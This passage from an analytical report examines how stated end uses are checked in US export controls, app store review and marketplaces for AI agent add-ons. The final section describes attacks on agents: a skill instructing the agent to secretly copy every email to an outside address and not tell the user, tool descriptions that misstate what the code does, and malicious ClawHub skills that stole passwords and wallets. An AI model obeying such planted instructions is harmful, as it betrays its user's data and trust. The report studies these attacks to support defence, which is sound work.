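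One company, declared as a recipient in Hong Kong, did not respond when BIS tried to arrange a visit and had no premises there. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, a published list of foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. Nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover. The check had shown that the declared address was probably false, but the company could use that address again without the extra scrutiny that a listing brings.

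The auditors criticised BIS for checking less than 1% of the items exported each year. BIS replied that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, pose no threat. This is a good point, because a programme that checked most of the dangerous shipments could still check less than 1% of all exports. The share of high-risk shipments that receive a check would be a more useful figure, but the auditors do not give one. They recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it ought to check. BIS refused, arguing that a numerical target would tempt staff to rush their visits. Targets can have that effect, but BIS already sets annual targets for checks, so it might as well base them on an estimate of the risk.

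### Blue Lantern's 27%

The State Department licenses exports of defence articles, such as weapons and their parts, and checks on the recipients through a programme called Blue Lantern. Officials may carry out a check before issuing a licence, between licensing and shipment, or after delivery. The department closed more than 350 cases in fiscal 2025 and judged 27% of them, or about 95, unfavorable, according to a summary of its report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The leading causes varied widely.

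| Cause of an unfavorable finding | Cases | What it implies about the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 55 | Unclear: the recipient may be hiding something or may object to the inspection |
| Derogatory information, or an unreliable foreign party | 29 | Doubt about the party, though perhaps not about this purchase |
| Unable to confirm the order or receipt of goods | 20 | The declared transaction may not be genuine |
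| Unable to confirm that the foreign party exists | 9 | The declared recipient may be fictitious |
| No secure storage | 5 | None: the recipient may be exactly who it claims to be |

The causes add up to 118, more than the number of unfavorable cases, so some cases presumably had more than one cause. Only the 29 entries about orders, receipts and the recipient's existence directly concern whether the declared transaction was real. Even if each entry was a separate case, they would make up about 8% of closed cases. Some of those recipients may just have lost their paperwork, and some of the recipients who refused to cooperate may have had the most to hide.

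Commerce would rate a refusal to cooperate as unverified, whereas the State Department counts it as unfavorable. State's 27% is therefore more comparable to Commerce's 20%, which includes the unverified checks, than to the 6% of Commerce's Russia and Belarus checks that were unfavorable. Using the 6% would make buyers of defence articles seem more than four times as likely to cause trouble. Even the fairer comparison is limited, because the two programmes cover different goods and buyers, and officials select the cases in different ways.

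Blue Lantern's unfavorable rate has also fallen. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg put the share of cases with inconsistent or unverifiable information at more than 40% in fiscal 2019 and 36% (123 of 341) in fiscal 2024. Buyers may have become more honest, but the rate could also have fallen because the department chose less suspicious buyers to check. Regional rates changed more sharply between fiscal 2024 and 2025, falling from 40% to 10% in sub-Saharan Africa and rising from 16.7% to 50% in South and Central Asia. The department had begun only about three checks in sub-Saharan Africa and about six in South and Central Asia in fiscal 2024, so one or two buyers could have moved the rates that far.

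### Why neither rate is the share of false declarations

Both programmes focus on cases where they expect to find problems, so their results do not represent exports as a whole. Suppose that exporters make 100,000 controlled shipments a year, that inspectors check the 1,000 most suspicious, and that 200 of these have false declarations. If 0.1% of the unchecked shipments also have false declarations, there are 299 in all, or 0.3% of shipments. If 5% of the unchecked shipments do, there are 5,150, or about 5%. Either way, the inspectors would report false declarations in 20% of the shipments they checked.

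A fairly small random sample would distinguish the two situations. If the inspectors also visited the recipients of 300 unchecked shipments, chosen by lottery, they would expect to find about 15 false declarations in the second situation and most likely none in the first. Those visits would be about a sixth of BIS's annual total. That is a lot of visits to buyers who mostly have nothing to hide, but BIS would learn whether its specialists' choices are any better than chance. The auditors concluded that BIS currently has "no real ability to measure" how much end-use checks contribute to compliance.

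An unfavorable rating can also follow a true declaration. A factory owner might buy a machine tool to make car parts, declare this truthfully, and sell the tool to an arms manufacturer two years later when business is bad. An inspector who found the tool missing could not tell from its absence whether the owner had lied in the declaration or changed the tool's use later. Closer study of the original declaration would not have revealed the change.

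The US government has a related problem with foreign governments that receive its weapons, even though it usually knows who the recipient is. These governments agree to use the weapons only for authorised purposes, to keep them secure and not to pass them on without permission. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents that could be violations of such terms. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and for most of the other incidents it could not show that it had decided whether the law required a report. Without those decisions, nobody can tell how many of the incidents were violations.

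The favorable ratings are uncertain too. The auditors of BIS examined the files for 25 of the 544 favorable checks, and their method did not include revisiting the recipients. A good file shows that an officer recorded the visit properly, but not that the officer saw everything. If a recipient deceived the officer, the check would still be rated favorable.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing three people of attempting that kind of deception. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro); Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. One of the three has since pleaded guilty, but no court has tried the allegations.

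According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers containing advanced AI chips, which exporters may not send to China without a licence. The company claimed to be the end user, and false documents supported the claim. Supermicro shipped the servers to the company, which had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. Prosecutors put the company's purchases in 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion. They allege that at least $510 million worth of servers ordered in a few weeks of April and May 2025 went to China, but they do not say that every server the company bought did.

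*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as a buyer's orders grew. One question was whether the buyer had enough data-centre space for the servers it was ordering. This is a good test of a stated purpose because it checks for something the buyer must have if its account is true. Prosecutors allege that the defendants responded with false leases, worked to lift the holds and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

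Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, for auditors to see in places where the company was supposed to be storing the real ones. Supermicro's own auditors visited one such warehouse in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and a broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers. The inspection was a post-shipment verification, a type of check that made up 97% of BIS's total in fiscal 2025.

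If the allegations are true, each new check led the defendants to fabricate something new: documents for the compliance staff, leases when the staff asked about capacity, and replicas for the inspectors. This takes effort, but not much compared with the value of the goods. If 3,000 replicas cost $1,000 each (both figures are invented), the total would be $3 million, or about 0.1% of the price of the servers. Inspectors would be harder to fool if they checked that the servers work, for example by choosing several boxes at random and asking to see those servers running.

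The Justice Department says the replicas were an attempt to pass the December inspection but doesn't say how the inspection turned out. Surveillance cameras had recorded the preparations, so investigators eventually had evidence that had not been staged for them. BIS was one of the agencies that led the investigation, and prosecutors unsealed the charges about three months after the inspection. The replicas therefore may not have fooled the government. They seem to have been more useful for deceiving the manufacturer, at least for a while.

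An earlier inquiry at Supermicro had also missed the alleged scheme. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that a 2024 investigation led by a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls. Court records indicate that the alleged smuggling was already under way. Eleven transactions are too few to rule out much. If one transaction in ten had been a diversion, investigators who picked 11 at random and recognised every diversion they saw would still have had about a 31% chance of finding none.

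Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in March 2027. Sun's plea does not prove the case against Chang or Liaw.

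Supermicro is not a defendant and says it is cooperating with the authorities. In August its board announced that a second internal investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company has received a grand jury subpoena about the indictment and its own compliance programme, as well as subpoenas and inquiries from BIS, the Securities and Exchange Commission and foreign authorities, according to *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026). *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in August for allegedly helping to forge documents that concealed illegal exports of AI servers to China. The nine reportedly include two Supermicro employees and a senior manager at the chip designer Nvidia.

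### Tests with a purpose that auditors invented

Investigators usually have to work out whether a stated purpose was false. GAO has sometimes avoided this by inventing both the buyer and the purpose, so that any approval is certain to be a mistake.

In a test reported in 2009, GAO used a bogus company and fictitious people to buy sensitive dual-use and military items from American manufacturers and distributors. The items included night-vision scopes of a kind US soldiers were using in Iraq and Afghanistan, and components for guided missiles and nuclear weapons. Ensign reports in *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls* that GAO also sent items undetected to a country it described as a known transshipment point for terrorist organisations and foreign governments.

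The sellers had not necessarily broken any rules. Export controls apply when an item leaves the country, but GAO had bought these items inside it, where there were few restrictions on their sale. According to Nextgov's *Sensitive military technology easily bought and sent to foreign countries* (2009), the chairman of the congressional subcommittee that held a hearing on the test complained that the law did not require sellers to do any background checks on buyers. The purchases show that a buyer could avoid making a declaration to the government by first buying the items domestically, but they provide little evidence of how well officials detect false declarations.

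A later test did involve an official decision. The Defense Logistics Agency passes surplus military equipment to police forces, and GAO applied on behalf of a police force that did not exist. The agency approved the transfer of about 100 controlled items worth $1.2 million, including night-vision equipment, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers* (2017). GAO lied about who was applying but had no unusual use to hide, because the programme is meant to supply police forces.

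One success proves that a programme can miss a false applicant, but not how often it does. GAO or the programme itself would have to repeat the test many times to measure that. If officials refused all of 59 invented applications, the programme could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 5% of applications of that kind. The miss rate could be higher for professional smugglers, who may prepare better than auditors do. Invented applications can't be used to measure false alarms, so the programme would also have to follow up genuine applicants it had turned away.

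### What liability for false statements adds

In export control, a lie about the end user or end use can be evidence of a crime or a crime in itself. Like the indemnity clause in OpenAI's terms, the threat of prosecution makes lying riskier than telling the truth.

Whether a penalty deters a smuggler depends on the chance of getting caught as well as on the size of the penalty. Suppose a middleman can make $1 million from a diversion and would face a $10 million fine if convicted. With a 5% chance of conviction, the expected fine is $500,000, so a middleman who cares only about money will go ahead. With a 20% chance, the expected fine is $2 million and the deal is no longer worth it. Inspections and liability therefore work better together, because a visit that exposes a false declaration also makes the threat of punishment more believable.

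Prosecutors do win cases that involve false statements, but the sentences vary widely. The BIS report for fiscal 2025 lists a man convicted of submitting false export documents to help smuggle stolen vehicles. He received six months of home confinement, two years of probation and a $4,000 fine, which a profitable smuggling business could treat as an expense. Another man, who sent guns to Mexico, received 27 months in prison, but only three of his seven convictions were for making false statements when buying firearms, so it is unclear how much of the sentence was for the lies. BIS counted 65 individuals and companies convicted that year, but their crimes also included money laundering and drug trafficking, so the total is not a count of false declarations.

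A false end-use declaration can help prosecutors convict an exporter even if it did nothing to stop the shipment and adds little to the prison sentence. If servers turn up in China, an exporter might plausibly blame a customer who resold them. That defense is much harder to make if the exporter helped write documents naming a false end user, because the documents suggest that the exporter knew the real destination from the start. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors are using the allegedly false records, leases and replicas to show that the defendants planned to deceive the company and the government.

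Punishment tends to come late, though, and some people avoid it. During the period the inspector general's staff examined, BIS opened 290 cases concerning exports to Russia or Belarus, and only seven had closed. Such cases generally take four to five years. Prosecutors can't try a defendant who stays abroad, as Chang apparently has, and a front company may have no assets left by the time anyone tries to collect a fine.

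Sellers are easier to penalise, because many are large firms with assets in the United States. In July 2025 BIS announced a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, for exports to Chinese parties on the Entity List of foreign organisations subject to special restrictions. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty, the legal maximum, against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, for exports to a listed party. BIS does not describe either case as involving false end-use declarations, but penalties of this size give sellers a reason to investigate their customers before officials do.

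In another case, the Justice Department describes a buyer named English who ordered servers from an American company in October 2023, supposedly for use in Thailand. The American company that made the chips for 600 of the servers tried to verify the Thai end user and could not, so the sale fell through before anything left the country. In April 2024, prosecutors allege, English tried to order another 500 servers for a different Thai company, and this time signed a certificate naming it as the end user. Prosecutors could use the signed certificate against him, but the seller could not tell from it whether the Thai company was real.

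## App stores: checking what an app says against what it does

An official who doubts an export declaration may have to fly to a warehouse to check it, and the servers there may be fake. Apple and Google have an easier task. Developers must submit the app along with their description of it, so reviewers can run the software and compare the two before any customer installs it, and again each time the developer updates it. App stores still contain more than a few false descriptions, so having the product is not enough to expose them.

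### What developers declare and what reviewers check

A developer submitting an app writes a description, chooses a category and lists the permissions the app needs, such as access to the camera or the user's location. Android grants minor permissions automatically but asks the user to approve more sensitive ones. Apple requires developers to explain each sensitive request in a sentence that users see when deciding whether to approve it, such as "We use your location to show restaurants near you".

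Both stores also ask developers what data their apps collect. Apple has published the answers as privacy labels since December 2020, and Google introduced a similar "Data Safety" label in 2022. On Google's form, developers state which of 14 categories of data, such as location and financial information, their app collects, which it shares with other companies, and for what purposes. Developers must also provide a privacy policy, a longer legal document that contains much of the same information. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) explains that nobody systematically checks the labels against the policies or against what the apps do. Apple's labels came with a note that "this information has not been verified by Apple", according to MacRumors' *More Than a Dozen Apps With 'Misleading or Flat-Out Inaccurate' Privacy Labels* (2021).

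The companies also check many other things. Apple reviews every new app and update. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) describes software that looks for malicious patterns, compares apps with one another and flags suspicious changes in updates, so human reviewers can focus on the doubtful cases. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes and keeps checking after release. In 2025 it also stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data.

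Software is getting better at assessing the reasons developers give for requesting permissions. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a test on 100 of these explanations, half of them marked by people as breaking the rules. A keyword filter missed 70% of the violations and wrongly flagged a third of the acceptable explanations. The best language model scored 93.5% for consistency, compared with 57.5% for the filter. But the models were tested only on the wording of the explanations, not on whether they were true. "We use your location to show restaurants near you" is an acceptable explanation even if the developer also sells the location to advertisers.

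Store rules seem to work best when a reviewer can see the violation. Google does not allow parental control apps to disguise themselves on a child's phone, which a reviewer can check from the name and icon. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) found no disguised apps among those it examined from Google's store. Of 20 similar apps that parents have to download from elsewhere, 17 used false names, such as "Settings" or "WiFi Service".

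### What the enforcement figures leave out

Apple publishes much more about its decisions than Google does. The figures below are from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* and press release, and from Google's annual summary.

| 2025 | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | Not given |
| Rejected or blocked before release | 2,093,244 submissions | More than 1.75 million apps |
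| Rejected for hidden or undocumented features | More than 22,000 submissions | Not given |
| Removed after release | 166,899 apps | Not given |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | More than 80,000 |

Apple rejected 23% of submissions, but not necessarily because they were dangerous. Hidden or undocumented features accounted for only about 1% of the rejections. Developers can submit the same app several times, and Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them, presumably in most cases because the developer had fixed something.

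The reasons for removal also varied. About 72,000 of the removed apps were merely out of date. Apple removed about 91,000 for fraud, and it says that nearly 59,000 apps were cases of "bait-and-switch", in which the developer got the app approved as, for example, a puzzle or a calculator and then altered it to commit financial fraud.

Each of those 59,000 apps had passed review at least once, so Apple's figures give a minimum for the number of bad apps that got through, but not a maximum, because Apple counts only the apps it eventually caught. Comparing the 59,000 with the 22,000 rejections for hidden features also doesn't give a reliable estimate of the share of deceptive apps that review catches, which would come out at 27%. The 22,000 are submissions, not apps, and some probably came from honest developers who forgot to mention a feature. Many of the 59,000 may have contained nothing wrong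 when the reviewers looked.

Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. Apple rejected more than 43,000 submissions for hidden features in 2024 (Apple, 2025) and about half as many in 2025. Over the same period, the number of developer accounts it closed rose by about a third, from 146,747 (MacRumors, *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data*, 2025). Google blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025, and Heise's *Google* reports that the company credits its preventive measures for the fall. That may be right, but a store would also catch fewer bad apps if their developers had become better at hiding what the apps do.

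As with exports, investigating a random sample would give an estimate of how many deceptive apps the reviews miss. If 1% of the roughly 2.2 million apps in Apple's store were deceptive, a thorough investigation of 3,000 would turn up about 30 and put the true share between roughly 0.7% and 1.4%. Apple reviews about 3,000 submissions every three hours, but a thorough investigation would take much longer than a review. Neither company's annual figures include an estimate of missed apps.

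### Apps that change after approval

A developer can build an extra feature into a harmless-looking app from the start and switch it on after Apple's reviewers have finished, without sending a harmful update. The feature can also depend on who opens the app, as in three cases that *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026) documents.

The researchers were studying unofficial stores that supply iPhone apps to people in Iran, and were surprised to find three of the apps in Apple's store too. One appeared there to be a simple video-sharing app, much like TikTok, but when opened on a device with an Iranian internet address, it became a popular Iranian service for classified ads. Another opened as a web browser and turned into an e-book reader. The third opened as a copy of Google Maps and turned into a different navigation app.

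A reviewer in California could have used the video app for weeks and seen only what the developer had declared. The researchers found the hidden version because they already knew the Iranian app and thought to look for it. They named these apps to show how Iranian companies evade sanctions, and they don't suggest that the hidden services robbed anyone. But gambling and scam apps use the same trick, and they would be no easier for a reviewer to spot.

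Some of the apps that get through this way clearly break Apple's rules. *Beyond App Markets* (2024) examined 517 iPhone apps that underground sellers promoted on the messaging service Telegram. Twelve were in Apple's own store with innocent-looking icons and descriptions, including a pornography app posing as an ordinary one. All 12 were gone by the time the researchers wrote up their findings. Those 12 apps are about 2% of the sample, but that isn't Apple's miss rate, because nobody knows how many of the other 505 were ever submitted to the store.

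How long a bad app stays available matters as much as whether the store removes it. An app removed after a day might defraud a few dozen people, while one that lasts a year might defraud thousands. Apple's figures for 2025 don't include how long the 59,000 bait-and-switch apps lasted, how many people installed them or who reported them. Individual removals do make the news, such as that of the Freecash app. iClarified's *Apple Blocked $2.2 Billion in Fraudulent App Store Transactions in 2025* (2026) cites Freecash as a recent example of bait-and-switch.

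Apps can also drift from their descriptions without anyone planning it. *Longitudinal Compliance Analysis of Android Applications with Privacy Policies* (2021) traced 268 Android apps through 5,240 versions released between 2008 and 2016. Newer versions were more likely than older ones to collect data in ways the privacy policy did not disclose. A plausible explanation is that programmers kept adding features and advertising code without updating the policy.

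Such changes are hard for users to notice. *Detecting and Characterising Mobile App Metamorphosis in Google Play Store* (2024) found that even leading apps on Google Play can change their appearance, description or developer, and that a new user can't see what an app used to be. Existing users rarely decide whether to install an update. On Apple's store, about 98.5% of updates install automatically. Someone who takes over a trusted app can therefore change what it does on the phones of people who chose it for another purpose.

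### CHABADA: comparing an app with its neighbours

Reviewers can't study every app closely, so researchers have tried to automate comparing an app's description with its behaviour. Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014) presented an influential early system, CHABADA, in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*. It is based on the idea that apps with similar descriptions should behave similarly. Sending text messages is normal for a messaging app but odd for a weather app, so judging what an app does requires knowing what its developer claims it is for.

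The researchers began with 22,521 free apps from Google Play, which they assumed were mostly harmless. A statistical model found words that tended to occur together in the descriptions and sorted them into 30 topics, such as "weather" and "travel". The researchers scored each app on the topics its description covered and used the scores to divide the apps into 32 groups. They then listed the sensitive functions in each app's code, meaning those that require a permission, such as reading the phone's location. Finally, they trained a separate model on each group to learn which of these functions were usual, and ranked the apps by how far they departed from their group's pattern.

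One app, a guide to London restaurants and pubs, stood out. Its description put it in the "navigation and travel" group, where apps normally read the phone's location. But it also read the phone's number and identifier and the user's list of accounts, which few apps in the group did, and sent this information to an advertising service that the description didn't mention.

The researchers inspected the five most unusual apps in each group, 160 in all. They judged that 42 (26%) were secretly acting against their users' interests and that another 20 (13%) were dubious. The other 98 were harmless. SoundCloud, for example, was unusual for its group because it records audio, but its users want it to do that. Two poker games stood out because they did not collect personal data, unlike many of the apps in their group. Comparing an app with others in its group can't detect bad behaviour that is normal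 for that group.

CHABADA's accuracy was easier to measure on 172 apps that the researchers already knew to be malicious. Many were altered copies of genuine apps, and the researchers paired each one with the description of the genuine app. CHABADA flagged 56% of the malicious apps and 16% of the harmless ones. When the researchers put all the apps into a single group, it flagged only 24% of the malicious ones, with almost as many false alarms as before. Grouping apps by their stated purpose had therefore more than doubled the detection rate. This is good evidence that a stated purpose can be useful if the checker can compare it with the app's behaviour.

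Later tests produced very different results. Kuznetsov, Gorla and colleagues improved their system in *Mining Android Apps for Anomalies* (2014), partly by removing the oddest apps before training it, and detected 74% of the same malicious apps. In *Revisiting Android App Categorization* (2023), Alecci and Bissyandé rebuilt the original system and tested it on 500 harmless apps and 500 malicious ones that had been on Google Play. It caught fewer than 20% of the malicious apps, and about 31% when they replaced the old topic model with a newer language model. The last column of the table applies each pair of rates to an imaginary store in which 1% of apps are malicious.

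| Test | Malicious apps flagged | Harmless apps flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHABADA, all apps in one group | 24% | 15% | 1.6% |
| CHABADA, grouped by Google Play category | 47% | 16% | 2.9% |
| CHABADA, grouped by description | 56% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Improved version, Kuznetsov and colleagues | 74% | 11% | 6.4% |
| Original method, retested by Alecci and Bissyandé | 19.6% | 13.6% | 1.4% |
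| Better grouping, Alecci and Bissyandé | 30.8% | 8% | 3.7% |

Some of the drop may be due to the smaller training set, which had 4,500 apps instead of more than 20,000. The choice of malicious apps could matter more. The 2014 teams used copies of genuine apps and gave them the descriptions written for the originals, so a mismatch was likely. The 2023 apps had been on Google Play with their own descriptions, which their developers could have written to match what the apps did. Someone who wants to read people's text messages can call the app a messaging app, and CHABADA would then not flag it. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the earlier point that harmful applicants, unlike harmless ones, adapt to a screen.

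Even a real mismatch may be trivial. *A First Look at Android Applications in Google Play related to Covid-19* (2020) applied CHABADA to 78 apps and found several that differed from the other apps in their groups, mostly by using harmless functions such as vibration.

*PrivacyAssist* (Nguyen, Di Tullio and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that runs partly on the user's phone. The system uses a language model to compare an app's permissions with the developer's Data Safety label and a general description of the app, and warns the user about discrepancies. Of 2,347 Android apps, only 16% were fully consistent.

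The other 84% are not necessarily deceptive. In many of the cases the system flagged, the developer may have filled in Google's form correctly. In the researchers' example, the system flagged Facebook because the app could read the user's call log and had not declared "call logs". But Google's form has no category with that name, and Facebook had declared that it collects contacts and messages. The system also flagged data that Facebook had declared but had no matching permission for, including financial information. An app doesn't need a permission to collect a card number that the user types in.

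### Why so many privacy labels are wrong

Researchers have tested privacy labels on a large scale, and their estimates of how many are wrong range from about a third to more than nine in ten. Much of the variation comes from what they compare the labels with. Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024), in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, ran Android apps and watched what they did. NowSecure, a company that sells privacy testing, tested iPhone apps. Khatun and Bello compared Android labels with the developers' privacy policies. So did Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026) in *PrivPRISM*, which also summarises the Arkalakis results.

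| Study | Apps | Labels compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Nearly 5,000 Android apps | Behaviour while running | 81% misrepresented their data practices |
| NowSecure | 23,300 iPhone apps | The company's own tests | 35% failed to disclose data they collected |
| Silva and colleagues | 7,770 Android games | Privacy policies | 53% had discrepancies |
| Silva and colleagues | 1,711 other Android apps | Privacy policies | 61% had discrepancies |
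| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 Android apps | Privacy policies | More than 90% had at least one inconsistency |

Running the app gives the best evidence, because a researcher can see what data leaves the phone. Comparing the app's privacy label with its privacy policy takes less work but reveals less, because the developer is responsible for both. If the two conflict, at least one is probably wrong or unclear, but both can be false even when they match.

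The 90% figure is the least reliable guide to how bad the problem is. Khatun and Bello checked each app on 28 points: whether the developer collects each of the 14 types of data, and whether it shares each of them. The language model they used to read the policies made some mistakes. If it misread 5% of the points at random, 76% of consistent apps would appear to have at least one inconsistency. Their finding that about a third of individual disclosures disagree is more reliable, because an error on one point affects only that point.

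None of these studies measured how many developers were lying, but there are good reasons to think that many were not. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) found that some developers declared more purposes for collecting data than they really had, which someone trying to hide surveillance would have no reason to do. Developers were still revising their labels ten months after Google's deadline, and about 37,000 apps whose labels had at first declared no data sharing later declared some. Silva and colleagues cite *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (Khedkar, Mondal and Bodden, 2024), which attributes inaccurate reporting to Google's abstract definitions and a lack of tools that would show developers what their own apps collect.

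Carelessness accounts for some of the rest. Silva and colleagues found that nearly 65% of the games they studied shared a privacy policy with another game. Twenty-one policies each covered more than 20 games, so they are unlikely to be accurate about every one.

Other disagreements come from ambiguity. Some developers write only that they "may share your information", without saying what type. Khatun and Bello treated this as covering everything the app collected, a cautious reading that may not be what the developer meant. They also suspect that when data goes to companies working on a developer's behalf, some developers mention it in the policy but leave it off the label. As *Lalaine* (2022) points out, Apple counts data as "collected" only if the app sends it over the internet, so a developer whose app reads a user's location but keeps it on the phone can truthfully leave it off the label.

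A false privacy label can look the same whether the developer lied or made a mistake. In 2021, a Washington Post journalist found that the game Satisfying Slime Simulator had a label reading "No Data Collected" but was sending the phone's advertising identifier to Facebook, Google and other companies. The developer may have lied, or may have added other firms' advertising code without finding out what it did. Users lost the same information either way. A store could learn more by telling developers about false labels and seeing how they respond. Most honest developers would correct the label, while a dishonest one might move the same code to another app.

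A wrong label is weak evidence of bad intent because so many honest developers make mistakes. Suppose that 1% of developers are malicious and all of them file false labels, while half of the honest developers get theirs wrong. Only about 2% of the developers with wrong labels would be malicious. The store would have good reason to require every wrong label to be corrected, but a wrong label alone would give it little reason to treat a developer as malicious.

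The same is probably true of some newer products. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) compared the public descriptions of customised chatbots with the instructions that control them. About 35% of 42,892 chatbots scored low for consistency. Missing information and mismatched details were common reasons, and relatively few cases involved malicious intent.

### Developers who say the stores got it wrong

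Apple removed Rave, an app for watching films with friends online, in August 2025. The company behind it filed several antitrust lawsuits in May 2026. According to iphonewalle (2026), the company says Apple cited "unspecified allegations of fraud and vague concerns about content moderation". The courts have yet to decide whether the removal was fair. Telling a fraudster exactly what gave an app away would make the next version harder to catch, but an honest developer who is told nothing can't fix the problem or show that there wasn't one.

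Developers can appeal, but they rarely win. Apple received 26,305 appeals against app removals in 2025 and restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. It received 10,127 appeals from developers whose accounts it had closed and restored 499, or 4.9%. Apple says most appeals fail because most of these cases involve fraud or illegality. This is plausible, since an appeal takes a fraudster little effort. But Apple is judging its own decisions, and a company reluctant to admit mistakes would produce the same figures. The figures also exclude honest developers who give up without appealing.

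The stores also try to prevent disputes. Google now checks for common problems, such as broken links to privacy policies, before a developer submits an app. It is introducing identity checks for developers who distribute Android apps outside its store, but will exempt students and hobbyists from the full process if they share their apps with only a limited number of devices. That is a sensible compromise, because the device limit also limits the harm someone could do by falsely claiming to be a hobbyist.

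Apps that contain AI agents make the reviewers' job harder. Apple has blocked updates to some popular "vibe coding" apps, which write software from a user's plain-language description. A developer can describe such an app truthfully without knowing what users will ask it to build, and the reviewer can't test software that doesn't exist yet. In May 2026, The Information reported that Apple was designing a system to let agent apps into the store while keeping its security and privacy standards. Registries of skills and tools for agents already face a related problem, because an agent may follow whatever a seller writes in the description.

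## Marketplaces for agent add-ons: descriptions that agents act on

App developers write descriptions for people, who can doubt or ignore them. Someone who publishes an add-on for AI agents is also writing for the agent, which may read the description to decide whether to use the add-on. A false description can therefore mislead the agent as well as its owner.

### What an add-on contains and who reads it

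A *skill* is a folder with a text file of instructions for a task, such as turning a report into slides, and sometimes programs for the agent to run. A *tool server* is a separate program that gives the agent functions, such as searching a database, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A *plugin* is a bundle that can contain both, though *@skills* (2026) shows that products define the term differently. In July 2026, nine of the 11 coding agents in *Harness Engineering* (2026) supported skills and eight supported MCP.

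When an agent starts up, it loads only the name and a short description of each skill, as *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) explains. It loads the full instructions once it decides that the skill suits the task. With a tool server, the agent plans its work from the descriptions and can't see the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that places orders on a financial exchange. According to its description, the user must approve each order, but the code submits orders immediately. An agent relying on the description would have no reason to ask the user first.

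A skill's full instructions can be dangerous even if it contains no code. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an email skill that instructed the agent to send a copy of every message to an outside address and keep quiet about it. That line would alarm most people, but an agent might follow it. A reviewer should therefore examine the instructions as part of the product, since the short description is only a claim about it.

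The agent follows the instructions with whatever access it already has. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, can run commands, change files and use the network. Unless the owner isolates OpenClaw, a bad skill can reach almost everything on the machine, according to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026).

### The ClawHub audits

Most OpenClaw users get their skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026, the security company Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills there were malicious and traced 335 of them to a single campaign (Underhill, 2026, *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*). According to CyberInsider, the skills imitated ordinary tools for finance, cryptocurrency, media and productivity. Later ones posed as security scanners. Once installed, the skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

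Attackers needed very little effort to publish skills with false descriptions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that a publisher needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. Antiy CERT, another security team, attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, and nothing distinguished those accounts in advance from those of honest new publishers.

Other audits of ClawHub produced very different rates. *ClawdPwned* examined about as many skills as Koi's first audit and judged far fewer to be malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published ClawHub's own automated verdicts. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scanned a sample from ClawHub and another marketplace, leaving out the most and least popular skills.

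| Audit | ClawHub skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, mid-February | More than 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 "likely malicious" | 1.9% |
| ClawHub's own verdicts, late May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| Pandey and colleagues, July–August | 2,362 | 85 with signs of malicious intent | 3.6% |

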